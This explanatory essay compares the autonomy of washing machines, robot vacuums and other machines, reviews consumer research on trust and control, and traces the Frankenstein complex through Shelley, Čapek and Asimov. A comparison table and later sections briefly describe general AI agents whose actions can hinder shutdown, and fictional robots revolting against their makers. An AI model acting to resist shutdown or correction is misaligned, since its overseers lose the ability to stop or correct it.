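# Why autonomous household machines do not alarm people, and the "Frankenstein syndrome"

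## What do washing machines and robot vacuum cleaners decide for themselves?

Household machines such as washing machines and robot vacuum cleaners carry out long tasks without a person directing each step, and few of their owners find this alarming. But the idea of an autonomous robot often brings up the fear of an artificial being that turns on its maker. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov named this fear the Frankenstein complex, after the scientist in Mary Shelley's 1818 novel. Many people now use "Frankenstein syndrome" loosely for any fear of machine autonomy, although the phrase also has a narrower meaning in robotics research. Proposed explanations for the contrast include culture, the look of the machines and real differences in what they can do.

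Chris Anderson, who ran the drone maker 3D Robotics, argued that people already live among robots such as dishwashers, washing machines and driers. He was speaking with panellists from BMW and the robot vacuum maker iRobot at CES, a consumer electronics trade show in Las Vegas, apparently in January 2015. The Guardian covered the discussion in *Robots are surrounding us, but humanity shouldn't be afraid... yet*. The panellists were responding to Elon Musk's warnings about artificial intelligence and to the killer robots of science fiction, and they considered such fears understandable but unfounded. All three worked for companies that sell automated machines, so they had a commercial reason to reassure people. Still, if a washing machine is already an autonomous robot, as Anderson's remark suggests, and washing machines are harmless, then autonomy alone cannot be what makes a robot dangerous.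 The strength of that argument depends on how much autonomy a washing machine has, and what kind.

### Automatic and autonomous machines

Once started, an automatic machine runs a fixed sequence regardless of conditions. Older washing machines came close to this. A small electric motor turned a shaft at a slow, steady speed, and cams on the shaft opened and closed switches in a set order to control the valves, pump and drum motor. This kind of timer runs the same cycle for a muddy football kit and a nearly clean tablecloth.

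An autonomous machine adjusts what it does to what its sensors detect. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines autonomy in *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), its reference for robot engineers, as the ability to perform intended tasks "based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". ISO adds that autonomy comes in degrees, which engineers can judge by how good a machine's decisions are and how independent it is of people.

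In *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, an essay on military robotics, Scharre (2015) described a common scale of machine complexity. At the bottom are "automatic" machines, which give simple mechanical responses, such as toasters, land mines and old thermostats. "Automated" machines are more complex and follow rules, such as programmable thermostats and self-driving cars. Some people reserve "autonomous" for machines that learn or otherwise behave in ways that nobody could have predicted directly from the code. Scharre conceded that the scale has no clear boundaries. A modern washing machine follows rules that its makers wrote, so it is automated on this scale, but it has a degree of autonomy under ISO's definition. ISO's definition is more useful for comparing appliances with robots because it treats autonomy as a matter of degree.

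Scharre's main complaint was that people use one word for separate things: the relationship between a machine and its human controller, the complexity of the machine, and the kind of decision it takes over. A mine and a toaster both work by simple switches, with no person involved after activation, yet the risks are nothing alike. A comparison between household machines and the ones people fear needs a slightly different division, into four components:

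- **Independence from an operator:** how long, and in what conditions, the machine works without a person directing it.
- **Range of possible actions:** everything the machine is able to do, including by mistake.
- **Who sets the goal:** whether a person or the machine determines what the work is for.
- **Resistance to correction:** whether the machine can act in ways that keep people from stopping or changing it.

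The list leaves out complexity because a complicated mechanism can serve a very narrow task. A machine resists correction, in the stricter sense, only if its own actions obstruct someone who is trying to stop it. Scharre noted that people often call a machine "fully autonomous" when humans are unable to intervene, but they may be unable to intervene simply because nobody is at home, as with a thermostat in an empty house.

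### How a washing machine sets its own cycle

A washing machine decides settings, such as litres of water or minutes of tumbling, by applying stored rules to sensor readings. A person has already loaded the drum, usually picked a programme, and pressed start.

A washing machine first estimates how much laundry it holds, and it can use its motor to do this because a full drum is harder to set turning than an empty one. If the motor applies a torque *T* and the drum speeds up at a rate *α*, then, leaving friction aside, the inertia of the drum and its load is *J* = *T*/*α*. A design in the European Patent Office's *Washing Machine* (2021) applies a fixed torque and calculates the weight from the drum's acceleration and speed. Reliable Parts' *Load Sensing*, a training page for repair technicians, describes the same stage in an LG front loader, where the drum spins up to roughly 120 revolutions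 per minute for about six seconds and the controller then estimates how much water the load needs.

Accelerating a washing machine's drum to measure its load carries some risk of damage. *An eDrive-Based Estimation Method of the Laundry Unbalance and Laundry Inertia* (Martinello, Rubino and Bojoi, 2021) therefore proposes a way to estimate the laundry's inertia while the drum keeps a constant average speed, and demonstrates it on a commercial machine. The method needs no extra sensor because it uses data from the existing motor control. The inertia estimate helps set the amounts of water and detergent, the water temperature and the tumbling time.

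Other machines weigh the laundry directly. Hooker and Poth (2022), in *Laundry Washing Machine Weight Sensing System*, a patent that belongs to the Chinese appliance maker Midea, set out a cycle for a top-loading machine that runs roughly as follows:

1. When the user opens the lid, the controller records the weight of the tub before any laundry goes in.
2. After the lid closes, the basket turns slowly while sensors on the suspension rods measure the weight of the dry load.
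3. Water starts to flow in. The controller can compare the growing weight with the level of free water at the bottom of the tub, which reveals how much water the fabric has soaked up. From such readings it selects a load type.
4. The load type determines the settings, which may include water temperature, soaking time, the stroke of the agitator, spin speed and the number of rinses.
5. The machine finishes filling, then washes, rinses, spins and resets itself.

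Absorption is informative because it varies so much between fabrics. According to Martinello and colleagues, shower towels can absorb about five times their dry weight in water. Hooker and Poth also include an optional turbidity sensor, which measures how cloudy the wash water is. Cloudiness indicates the amount of dirt, and how long the water takes to stop getting cloudier gives a clue to the kind of dirt, since grease dissolves slowly.

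The machine makes another decision for the spin. Above about 100 revolutions per minute, the laundry sticks to the wall of the drum, and any lump on one side stays there. A lump of mass *m* at radius *r* adds a torque of *m* · *g* · *r* · sin *θ*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *θ* is the lump's angle from the vertical. This torque rises and falls once per turn, and the size of the variation indicates how uneven the load is. For a lump of 750 grams in a drum with a radius of 25 centimetres (an assumed figure), the peak is 0.75 × 9.81 × 0.25, or about 1.8 newton-metres.

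The imbalance matters because the drum's suspension resonates at certain speeds, typically 150 to 300 revolutions per minute, which the drum has to pass through. When Martinello and colleagues measured the effect on a commercial machine, 300 grams of imbalance moved the washing unit by about 5 millimetres. With 750 grams it moved by close to 10, the most they consider safe where the gap to the cabinet is 15. They predict 20 millimetres for 1,500 grams, enough for the unit to hit the cabinet. The usual remedy is to stop the drum and start again so that the laundry falls into a new arrangement, which may well be why a washing machine sometimes begins to spin, stops and starts again. Some machines instead let water into the lifters, the ridges inside the drum, as a counterweight.

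### A small example of fuzzy logic

The rules that turn readings into settings often use fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "the load is very dirty" can be partly true. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose sensors rate dirt at 70 and grease at 20, both on a scale from 0 to 100. As dirt rises from 50 to 100, "moderately dirty" goes from fully true to false, and "very dirty" goes from false to fully true. A reading of 70 makes "moderately dirty" true to degree 0.6 and "very dirty" true to degree 0.4. "Not greasy" gives way to "greasy" in the same way, but over the whole scale, so a reading of 20 makes them true to degrees 0.8 and 0.2. Four rules then apply, each to the same degree as the less true of its two conditions.

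| If the load is | Truth of the two conditions | Strength of the rule | Wash time |
|---|---|---|---|
| moderately dirty and not greasy | 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.6 | 20 minutes |
| moderately dirty and greasy | 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.2 | 30 minutes |
| very dirty and not greasy | 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.4 | 35 minutes |
| very dirty and greasy | 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.2 | 50 minutes |

The controller averages the four times, weighted by strength: (0.6 × 20 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.4 × 35 + 0.2 × 50) ÷ 1.4 = 42 ÷ 1.4 = 30 minutes. If the dirt reading rises to 80, the same calculation gives about 32 minutes. A cruder controller with a single cut-off at 75 would jump from one time to another when the reading crossed 75.

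Husin, Ahmad and Mamat (2022), in *Four inputs-one output fuzzy logic system for washing machine*, simulated a larger version. They used fabric, type of dirt, dirtiness and weight as inputs, with three labels for each, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 rules. They merged the outputs of the rules into one shape on a graph and took the centre of its area, instead of using a weighted average of fixed times. One set of readings gave a wash of 35.3 minutes, and the same calculation without the weight gave 34.45. They concluded that the fourth input gets clothes cleaner, but they washed no clothes, and a difference of less than a minute in one worked case is weak evidence. Their rule table is more useful for showing how confined the machine's choices are, since all 81 rules end in a wash time between very short and very long.

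### How a robot vacuum cleaner finds its way

A robot vacuum cleaner has a harder job, because furniture gets moved, people walk about and homes have different layouts. The first Roomba, which iRobot put on sale in 2002, worked without a floor plan. Its inventor, Joe Jones, explained in Nautilus' *Don't Fear the Robot* that a position-sensing system would have added more than $1,000 to the cost in about 2000, which ruled out cleaning in back-and-forth rows. The robot had to work "without knowing where it was".

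Jones used behaviour-based programming, in which each behaviour links a sensor reading to a response and an order of priority determines which response the robot follows. In simplified form, if a sensor under the robot detects a drop, the robot backs away. If there is no drop but the bumper has hit something, it turns and moves in a new direction. Otherwise, it continues its spiral or straight line. VentureBeat's *Sweeping changes* lists the early repertoire as spirals, room crossings, wall-following and random changes of angle after a collision, and notes that these robots covered some areas more often than others. The path looked random, but Jones has said it wasn't, according to a book extract in Engadget's *Hitting the Books*. Every so often the robot followed a wall instead of bouncing off it. The extract likens the machine to an insect that reacts without planning.

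Rules of this kind can go wrong in ways that are more comic than sinister. *Notes on autonomous agents from The Army of None*, which excerpts a later book by Scharre, describes a Roomba that went into a bathroom and pushed the door shut behind it. Its program had no representation of doors or of being stuck.

New Atlas reported that the Roomba 980 of 2015 could chart a room, locate itself in it and clean in parallel lines, whereas earlier models could only approximate the size of the area. The technique is called visual simultaneous localisation and mapping. In outline, sensors on the wheels and under the body measure how far the robot has travelled and in which direction. Small errors in those measurements add up, so a low-resolution camera also picks out patterns of light and dark. When the same pattern reappears, the software corrects its estimate of the robot's position and updates the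 map, which shows which parts of the floor still need cleaning.

Neato's Botvac scanned the room with a laser before it began to clean, while iRobot's Roomba 980 built its map as it cleaned, according to CIO's *iRobot's new Roomba 980 vacuum features room-mapping technology and Wi-Fi*. TechRepublic's teardown, *Cracking Open the Roomba 980 robot vacuum*, found more than 15 sensors. The later i7 kept its maps between cleaning sessions, which IEEE Spectrum's *Roomba i7 Review* identified as what set it apart from its predecessors.

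A robot vacuum that maps its surroundings plans a route, which a washing machine never does. The extra computation gives the robot no new purpose, because it still does the same cleaning as a robot that finds its way by bumping into things. Planning probably also makes the robot easier to predict, since an owner can guess the next pass from the last one.

### Five machines compared

The table shows ratings for five machines on the four components. A general AI agent here means a program that uses software tools to pursue open-ended tasks. The ratings are rough judgements, since there is no agreed unit for any of the components.

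| Machine | Independence from an operator | Range of possible actions | Who sets the goal | Resistance to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | High: runs unattended for months | Tiny: heating on or off | A person sets the temperature | None |
| Washing machine | High during a cycle, but a person loads and starts it | Small: fill, heat, turn, drain, lock the door | A person picks the programme | None, apart from a safety lock on the door |
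| Robot vacuum cleaner | High: many models run to a timetable | Small, but spread over a whole floor | A person chooses when, and often where, to clean | None: anyone can pick it up |
| Driverless car | High on roads it can handle | Moderate, with the power to kill | A person chooses the destination | None by design, though a passenger may have few controls |
| General AI agent | Varies, often high for long tasks | Very wide: write code, send messages, operate other systems | A person sets the task, and the agent sets many intermediate goals | Disputed: its range can include actions that hinder a shutdown |

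The five machines in the table barely differ in their independence from an operator. The thermostat has as much of it as any of them, and Scharre used it to make this point, noting that it works unsupervised when the owner leaves the house but can still do only a limited set of things. The machines differ more in the range of their actions and, less sharply, in who sets the goal. Scharre observed that a person still chooses the destination even in an "autonomous car". Whether such differences of degree ever amount to a difference in kind is a separate question.

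The washing machine's door lock is the closest any household appliance comes to resisting a person, because it stops them from opening the door mid-cycle. But engineers added the lock to protect the user, attempts to switch the machine off don't trigger it, and unplugging the machine still ends the wash.

### What counts as a robot

Anderson's remark also depends on the word "robot", whose meaning engineers do not agree on. ISO defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that performs locomotion, manipulation or positioning. A draft revision, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), keeps this wording. A robot vacuum cleaner clearly qualifies because it moves around by itself, and ISO counts cleaning among the tasks of a service robot. The washing machine is a borderline case. It has a program, a motor and some autonomy, but it stays in place, so it qualifies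 only if tumbling clothes counts as manipulation. A modern washing machine does meet Scharre's looser definition, which requires a machine with nobody on board, some autonomy and at least a crude ability to sense and react to its surroundings.

Nextgov's *What Exactly is a Robot?* (2016) collected the views of several specialists. Alonzo Kelly, a robotics professor at Carnegie Mellon University, sided with Anderson: "Your washing machine is a robot." Kate Darling, who studied robot ethics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubted that people generally agree on any formal definition. She used the word only for things with bodies, which excludes chatbots and other software. Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, cared less about whether a technology has a body than about whether its makers designed it to look after itself without much guidance. The law professor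 Neil Richards and the computer scientist William Smart proposed that a robot is a built system that "displays both physical and mental agency" but is not biologically alive. The word "displays" makes the answer depend partly on how a machine appears to an onlooker, and a washing machine gives little impression of having a mind.

The word "robot" is hard to define partly because it came from the stage and only later reached engineering. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, about a war between robots and humans, introduced it in the early 1920s. According to Nextgov, by the end of that decade people were applying it to almost any machine that took over a human job. A cigarette dispenser was a "robot salesman", and the sensor behind a traffic light was a "robot traffic director". Some specialists add that people tend to drop the label once a machine becomes familiar. Richards and Smart thought the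 definition mattered in practice, because lawmakers who think of robots as a kind of person might regulate their form when they should regulate their function.

Outside engineering, people usually have a much narrower idea of a robot than any of these definitions. The novelist and robotics engineer Daniel Wilson told Nextgov that most people, if asked what a robot is, will describe "a person made out of metal". They would not think of either appliance in Anderson's laundry room. ISO's draft has a separate entry for the humanoid robot, which has a body, head and limbs and looks and moves like a human.

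## How do people react to machines that act on their own at home?

People who own robot vacuum cleaners generally like them, and some owners give them names. But consumers expect an appliance to be riskier when it acts on its own, and some people would rather keep doing the work themselves. So autonomous appliances do cause some unease, although the complaints have little in common with science fiction stories about robots. Most of the evidence comes from marketing research on why people buy or reject products, and from human-robot interaction, the study of how people use robots and respond to them.

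### How risky autonomous appliances seem

Rijsdijk and Hultink (2003), in *Honey, have you seen our hamster?*, asked consumers to judge domestic products with different levels of autonomy, from none to high. Consumers thought the more autonomous products offered greater advantages but were harder to understand and use, and more likely to malfunction. The title is presumably a joke about a pet lost in an accident with a robot vacuum cleaner.

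The same two researchers, who worked at Dutch universities, later compared particular appliances in *How Today's Consumers Perceive Tomorrow's Smart Products* (Rijsdijk and Hultink, 2009). They posted questionnaires to members of a consumer panel and received 184 usable replies. They used a conjoint design, in which people judge versions of a product that differ in a few features, so researchers can work out how much each feature affects the judgments.

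In one half of the study, 84 people judged a washing machine, a lawn mower or a vacuum cleaner, always a type of product their household already owned. Each person received eight cards, one for each combination of low or high autonomy, adaptability (learning from experience) and reactivity (responding directly to events). They ranked the cards from least to most risky, then scored each one from 1 to 7. They did the same for complexity, advantage and two other qualities.

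High autonomy raised the perceived advantage of a product by 1.40 points on average, but it raised the perceived risk by 2.05. The effects on risk and complexity varied between appliances:

| Appliance | People who judged it | Effect of high autonomy on perceived risk | Effect on perceived complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washing machine | 28 | +1.19 | −1.03 |
| Lawn mower | 24 | +2.35 | +0.36 (not significant) |
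| Vacuum cleaner | 32 | +2.60 | +0.50 (not significant) |

The less autonomous washing machine recommended a programme and left the choice to the user, while the more autonomous one chose the programme and started it. Respondents thought the second machine was simpler. Rijsdijk and Hultink's two studies gave different results on complexity, and they hypothesized that this was because autonomy makes a product seem easier when it takes over a difficult decision, but not when it takes over physical work.

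Perceived risk rose least for the washing machine, which fits the idea that people are especially relaxed about washing machines. But it still rose, and the comparison between appliances is not fair, because the less autonomous versions of the mower and vacuum cleaner already did some things by themselves and the extra abilities on the cards differed between products. The groups were also small. The method may have exaggerated all the differences, since people who have to put eight cards in order will look for reasons to separate them.

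Marketing researchers use "risk" for several possible losses, including wasted money, wasted time, embarrassment and physical harm. The most important is performance risk, the chance that a product will do its job badly. Rijsdijk and Hultink predicted that autonomy would increase this risk because consumers may expect a machine to fail at tasks they used to do themselves. A high risk score for the vacuum cleaner therefore probably reflects doubts about how well it cleans more than fears for anyone's safety, though a single score cannot separate the two.

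Features other than autonomy also worried people. In the other half of the study, 100 respondents judged washing machines, refrigerators and digital cameras that varied in how many functions they had and how well they worked with other devices. Products with the most functions scored 2.82 points higher on risk than those with the fewest. A washing machine that could work with many other devices scored 5.73 for risk, against 3.10 for one that could work with few. Respondents also thought the machine that worked with many devices suited their habits and needs less well.

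Consumers seem to have found a machine with more functions, and so a wider range of possible actions, at least as risky as one that starts by itself. The comparison is rough because different people judged different features, but it suggests that even shoppers working from a card distinguish between how long a machine works alone and how much it can do.

### Living with a robot vacuum cleaner

People may feel differently about a machine after living with it for a few months. Jodi Forlizzi and Carl DiSalvo observed households that had started to use a Roomba. *Housewives or Technophiles?* (Sung, Grinter and colleagues, 2008) reports their finding that people cleaned more often and developed bonds with their robots. Forlizzi later compared the Roomba with a lightweight upright Hoover. After a year, the Roomba was still in use, but another vacuum cleaner had replaced the Hoover.

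Studies in people's homes take a lot of work and often have fewer than 20 participants. To find out how common these reactions were, Sung and colleagues surveyed 379 Roomba owners online. Of these, 276 had watched the robot for fun as it ran, and 217 had demonstrated it to other people. Fewer treated it as a living thing: 135 attributed a gender to it, 87 had a name for it, 44 attributed a personality to it, and 43 had bought it a costume.

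Some owners attributed motives to the robot, saying, for example, that it favoured a particular spot in the home. A few thought it tried to communicate with people or other Roombas. Some of the personalities they described were unflattering, such as "temperamental", "stubborn" and "naughty two year old". These owners were describing something closer to a badly behaved pet than to the machines with wills of their own in fiction, which are usually a threat. People who had pets were more likely to say that their Roomba had a personality.

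Owners who had named their Roomba were more satisfied with it than those who had not (4.99 against 4.57 on a seven-point scale), as were owners who gave it a personality (5.16 against 4.60). Sung and colleagues could not tell whether treating the robot this way made owners happier with it or whether happier owners were more likely to treat it this way. *Investigating the Effects of Intelligent Products on Psychological Ownership*, a Bangor University thesis, gives some support to the first explanation. It concludes that autonomy makes people less willing to buy a product because they feel less in control of it, and so feel less strongly that it is theirs. Giving the product a human first name increased people's feelings of control and ownership, especially when they chose the name themselves. The Roomba owners also most often chose human names, such as Sarah, Alex and Joe.

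How owners used the robot also suggests that they trusted it. Before they had a Roomba, people tended to vacuum at weekends or other days when they were at home. Afterwards, some let the robot clean unwatched while they were at work or asleep.

Many owners changed their homes to suit the robot, a practice known as "roombarization". Of the 379 owners, 180 had cleared away wires, moved furniture, tucked in the tassels of rugs or made similar changes, 38 of them before they first switched the robot on. Sung and colleagues report no resentment about these changes and present them as one of the ways owners helped the robot to clean.

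Owners complained mostly about dirt. Almost two-thirds still did some vacuuming by hand, because the robot left fine dust in the carpet, could not handle pet hair or missed corners and stairs. Among these people, satisfaction fell from 5.13 for those who rarely had to clean by hand to 3.63 for those who always did. They had experienced the performance risk that Rijsdijk and Hultink had in mind.

#### Who the surveys leave out

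The survey describes contented owners well, but it is weaker evidence about people in general. Anyone who found a robot in the house disturbing would probably not have bought one. Sung and colleagues also recruited more than 90% of their respondents through the San Francisco pages of Craigslist. The respondents were young and well educated, and nearly half had a technical background. Only 20% called themselves science fiction fans, so a liking for science fiction does not explain why the rest were so relaxed.

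About four in five respondents had also owned a Roomba for a year or less. *Robots in the Wild* (2009) warns that people's first responses to a technology, known as novelty effects, can differ from their later habits. Watching a vacuum cleaner for fun may well be a novelty effect. Fear may be one too, if some people are nervous in the first week and then forget about it.

There is less evidence about people who stop using their robots. Sung and colleagues did not survey former users, and called hearing from them a critical next step. In *Dynamics of Human-Robot Interaction in Domestic Environments*, Fink (2014) observed that domestic robots had spread less easily than expected. The reasons were unclear, Fink wrote, because researchers had seldom followed ordinary households for long. Fink therefore gave a Roomba to each of nine households and studied them for six months to find out what helps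 or hinders lasting use. The households did not have to buy the robot, which avoids one problem with surveys of owners, but nine households are too few to show how often people in general abandon it.

### People who would rather do the work themselves

Some people avoid autonomous products because they find meaning in doing tasks by hand, a reason unrelated to how well the products work. In the field studies and experiments reported in *Meaning of Manual Labor Impedes Consumer Adoption of Autonomous Products* (De Bellis, Johar and Poletti, 2023), people who found a lot of meaning in manual tasks rated autonomous products less favourably and adopted them less often.

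According to the American Marketing Association's *Autonomous products like robot vacuums make our lives easier* (2023), a press release about the research, chores such as cleaning may not make people happy but can still add meaning to their lives. The effect appeared whether or not a task was central to someone's identity, so it isn't limited to people such as keen cooks. The researchers think that habits such as washing dishes by hand or preferring a manual car may indicate who feels this way.

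De Bellis and colleagues also found that people who valued manual work became more willing to adopt an autonomous product when the researchers pointed out other sources of meaning, such as something worthwhile they could do with the time saved. Some companies already advertise this way. The German manufacturer Vorwerk promotes its Thermomix cooking machine with the promise of "more family time".

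Unlike a worry about malfunction, this objection wouldn't be resolved by building a better machine, because a robot that cleaned perfectly would take away even more of the work. It also doesn't involve fear of the machine. Someone who likes mowing the lawn can reject a robot mower while believing that it is entirely safe and obedient.

### Dependence and loss of control

Other people worry about how relying on such products will affect them. Marketing researchers call one version of this worry "perceived disempowerment", the feeling that a product reduces a person's freedom to choose or act. In *To Be or Not to Be in Thrall to the March of Smart Products*, Schweitzer and Van den Hende (2016) looked for this feeling by showing 134 people a description of an imaginary health monitor and giving them five minutes to write down its advantages and disadvantages. The device could take blood samples,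 record meals and exercise, recommend groceries and send data to a doctor.

The participants listed 280 advantages and 197 disadvantages. Disempowerment was one of the most common categories of disadvantage, with 73 statements (37%). Of these, 56 were about depending on technology and losing the ability to judge for oneself what a healthy life is, and 17 were about taking less responsibility. One person feared "stultification because you no longer think for yourself".

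A health monitor is more intrusive than a washing machine, so the percentage might differ for ordinary appliances. But the open-ended question is a strength, because participants raised dependence without being prompted. They worried that they would become less capable even if the device worked correctly.

Schweitzer and Van den Hende then ran two experiments. In the first, which used music apps, greater autonomy made people feel disempowered, and this made them less willing to adopt the app. In the second, letting users intervene in what a smart home product does reduced the feeling of disempowerment. It also made people more willing to adopt the product, except for early adopters of technology, who were equally willing with or without the option. The researchers had expected this exception, reasoning that early adopters already trust such products to work well.

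They also use Microsoft Word's autocorrect to illustrate what annoys people about machines that make decisions. Many users turn it off because it makes changes they do not want. Autocorrect acts against the user's wishes in a small way, but the user can undo the change or disable the function.

A larger survey found similar concerns about smart products as a whole. *Smart Product Breakthroughs Depend on Customer Control*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports on a representative sample of 1,007 people in Western Europe, surveyed with an appliance manufacturer and a non-profit organisation. The respondents valued the time and effort that smart products save. They feared losing control, mainly over their lives in general, by relying too much on the products, and over their personal data. The second fear is about who receives information from the machine, usually a company. A robot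 vacuum cleaner with no network connection could be just as autonomous without raising that problem.

### Control over different household tasks

How much control people want depends on the task. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people at an American university about a wheeled household robot called Stretch. Participants watched a video of the robot and read about four ways of controlling it. They then rated how much agency, or control over their actions and the results, they would feel with each one.

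The researchers fitted a statistical model to the ratings, which ran from 1 to 5. Let *A* be 1 if the robot acts autonomously and 0 if it does not, and let *T* be 1 if a third party, such as the manufacturer or a hired operator, programs or controls it. For someone who has not expressed trust in the third party, the predicted rating is:

3.365 − 0.865*A* − 1.996*T* + 0.980*AT*

| How the robot works | *A* | *T* | Predicted sense of agency |
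|---|---|---|---|
| The user steers it by remote control | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |
| The user teaches it tasks, which it then does by itself | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| A professional operator steers it remotely | 0 | 1 | 1.4 |
| It is fully autonomous, with the manufacturer's program | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Autonomy lowers the rating by 0.865 when no third party has a role. When a third party is involved, autonomy makes almost no difference, because an adjustment of +0.980 nearly cancels that drop. Participants felt about as powerless with a stranger steering the robot as with nobody steering it. The predicted rating for the remotely operated robot rises to 2.6 if the user trusts the operator.

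Yang and colleagues conclude that third parties reduce people's sense of agency more than autonomy does. This is reasonable, but the robots also differed in other ways. The fully autonomous one could start some tasks without a command, while the owner of the robot that learned from its user could take over with a controller at any time. Who sets the goal and how easily the user can correct the machine may therefore explain part of the gap between 2.5 and 1.5.

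Participants also ranked the four robots for particular tasks. They preferred the two autonomous robots for watering plants and fetching the mail while the owner is away. More than 90% of those who said little was at stake ranked one of these two first. Over a third worried about security or trust, for example that a remote operator would see their packages and address.

Participants most often wanted to control the robot themselves when the task was feeding a dog or playing board games with an ill mother. Some preferred a human operator to an autonomous robot for these tasks. One compared this to hiring a pet sitter, and another thought the mother would be less lonely with a person operating the robot. People who distrusted outside operators all preferred a robot they had taught themselves.

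Participants most wanted control when a mistake could harm someone's health. The two examples were preparing a snack for a child with allergies and fetching prescribed medicine for someone recovering from surgery. Participants overwhelmingly chose to steer the robot themselves and ranked the fully autonomous robot last. "I only trust myself here," one wrote. Fetching pills is no harder for a robot than fetching the mail, so the difference lies in the harm a mistake could do.

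The percentages are only a rough guide because there were just 21 participants, 18 of them women and all aged between 18 and 34. They were also imagining robots they had never used. Still, their views on autonomy varied sensibly with the job, and most were happy to delegate a job if they could tolerate a mistake.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Language Environment*, studied robots that don't yet exist by having people play them. In groups of four, 52 participants cleaned an apartment together in virtual reality. In each group, one person played the human, one played a cleaning robot and two played robots with arms. They could talk freely and had to work out the jobs for themselves.

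The human took part in about three-quarters of the 78 jobs, usually alongside several robots. A single robot worked alone on just over 6%. The game encouraged cooperation, so these figures don't necessarily show that people like to stay involved. Only the human could move the sofa or reach the high shelf, for example. People also played the parts of the robots, so the robots had ordinary human judgement. The exercise is better evidence of how a household might divide its chores with capable robots than of how much independence anyone would want to give them.

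### Whether people fear a takeover at home

A takeover here means that machines act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Complaints about household machines involve parts of this. Autocorrect overrides what someone meant to write, and users cannot correct a product that gives them no way to intervene. The experiments by Schweitzer and Van den Hende suggest that many people care about being able to intervene. But in these examples people lack control because of the product's design, and the machine does nothing to keep control for itself.

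The MIT Sloan article links people's reactions more closely to the idea of takeover. It argues that many people are suspicious of advanced technology because robots in Greek myths and Hollywood films tend to cause disaster when they take control. Its examples are much more mundane: someone who stops wearing a smartwatch because of its constant nudges, and a driver reluctant to let go of the wheel of an autonomous car. The stories may well contribute to people's unease, but neither of the two main fears the article reports from the survey, over-reliance and loss of data, depends on a machine having desires or resisting people.

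Researchers have rarely asked owners directly about robots taking over. Sung and colleagues' questionnaire covered ownership, cleaning, other activities with the robot and personal details, and ended with a blank box for comments. A respondent who was afraid of a Roomba would have had little reason to mention it. Marketing studies have a similar limitation because their questions are about buying and using products.

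Answers in people's own words are therefore more informative. Yang and colleagues collected written explanations for every ranking. Their participants had just read about a robot that could start tasks without a command and that nobody could switch off remotely. In the reported answers, people wrote about mistakes, privacy, reliability and wanting to make important decisions themselves. None of the participants quoted was afraid that the robot would refuse to stop.

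## What is the Frankenstein syndrome, and where did the idea come from?

Asimov's term "Frankenstein complex" dates from 1947. "Frankenstein syndrome", which is not a medical diagnosis, was the title of a philosopher's 1995 book on genetically engineered animals, and a 2004 article on humanoid robots gave it the narrower meaning it has in robotics. People who use either name may have any of four claims in mind:

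- Making an artificial being is wrong in itself, because it oversteps a limit on what humans may do.
- The being will turn on its maker.
- The maker's real fault is to abandon the being after making it.
- The monster stands for something that people fear in themselves.

A person can accept one of these claims and reject the rest. Someone might think that building a human-like robot is blasphemous even if the robot would always obey. The claims also have different implications for a washing machine, and a good account of the fear should explain why household appliances don't alarm people.

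### Shelley's novel and Čapek's play

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a student called Victor Frankenstein brings an artificial man to life, then runs away in fright. The creature, which has no name, learns to speak without his help, and people drive it off because of how it looks. It asks Frankenstein to make it a female companion. He agrees, but tears her apart before finishing her. The creature then kills Frankenstein's best friend and his bride, and Frankenstein dies while pursuing it.

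Film versions encourage audiences to see the creature as evil from the start, as Aberystwyth University notes in a web page on technophobia. In the novel, it becomes violent only after its maker and everyone else it meets have rejected it. It tells Frankenstein, "Do your duty towards me, and I will do mine," and later, "You are my creator, but I am your master."

The religious warning is partly a later addition. In the novel, Frankenstein warns "how dangerous is the acquirement of knowledge". But Shelley's best-known remark about rivalling God comes from her introduction to the 1831 edition, quoted in the magazine The New Atlantis, where she warned that a person's attempt to imitate the Creator's work would have a "supremely frightful" effect.

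The novel also contains something close to a modern takeover scenario. Frankenstein destroys the companion because he fears that she "might refuse to comply with a compact made before her creation", and that the pair might have children who would endanger the human species.

Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* (1920) moved the story from a student's laboratory to a factory. A company makes artificial workers that look like people and sells them as cheap labour. Governments arm the workers, who eventually revolt and kill everyone except a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. CSSIS's *Techno Animism versus Replacement Theory* (2023) traces the standard Western story of the evil robot to this play.

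Čapek's robots are more like household machines than Shelley's creature is, because customers buy them to save work. Their owners rely on them for nearly everything, rather than abandoning them as Frankenstein abandons his creature. But the robots can do many more things than a washing machine can, and the same robot that runs a factory can also carry a gun.

### Asimov's Frankenstein complex

According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Frankenstein Monster*, Asimov introduced the term "Frankenstein complex" in his March 1947 short story "Little Lost Robot". His robots obey three built-in laws. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey people and the Third requires it to protect itself, but only where the earlier laws allow.

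In "Little Lost Robot", engineers have weakened the First Law in a few robots, and one of these hides among dozens that look identical. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin wants to destroy them all. A colleague replies that her Frankenstein complex "has a certain justification—hence the First Law in the first place", which Wiktionary's *Frankenstein complex* gives as the first use of the term. Calvin is right to worry, because the safeguard has been weakened, and at the end of the story the hidden robot tries to attack her.

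Outside his fiction, Asimov was less sympathetic to the complex, which he described as "the unreasoning human fear of robots". He said that from 1939 he had written stories that "self-consciously combated" it by making robots the friends and servants of humanity. In his introduction to *The Rest of the Robots* (1964), he complained that earlier magazine stories had only one plot, in which robots were created and destroyed their creator. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls this "a trifle disingenuous", because several writers had published stories about likeable robots before he did. One such story, Eando Binder's "I, Robot", appeared in January 1939.

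Asimov argued that people should think of a robot as "simply another artifact". Knives have hilts, stairs have banisters, electric wiring has insulation and pressure cookers have safety valves. The three laws are meant to make robots safe in the same way. Asimov added that making a robot is no more an invasion of God's territory than making anything else. He was rejecting both the claim that robots are a transgression and the claim that they are bound to turn on their makers.

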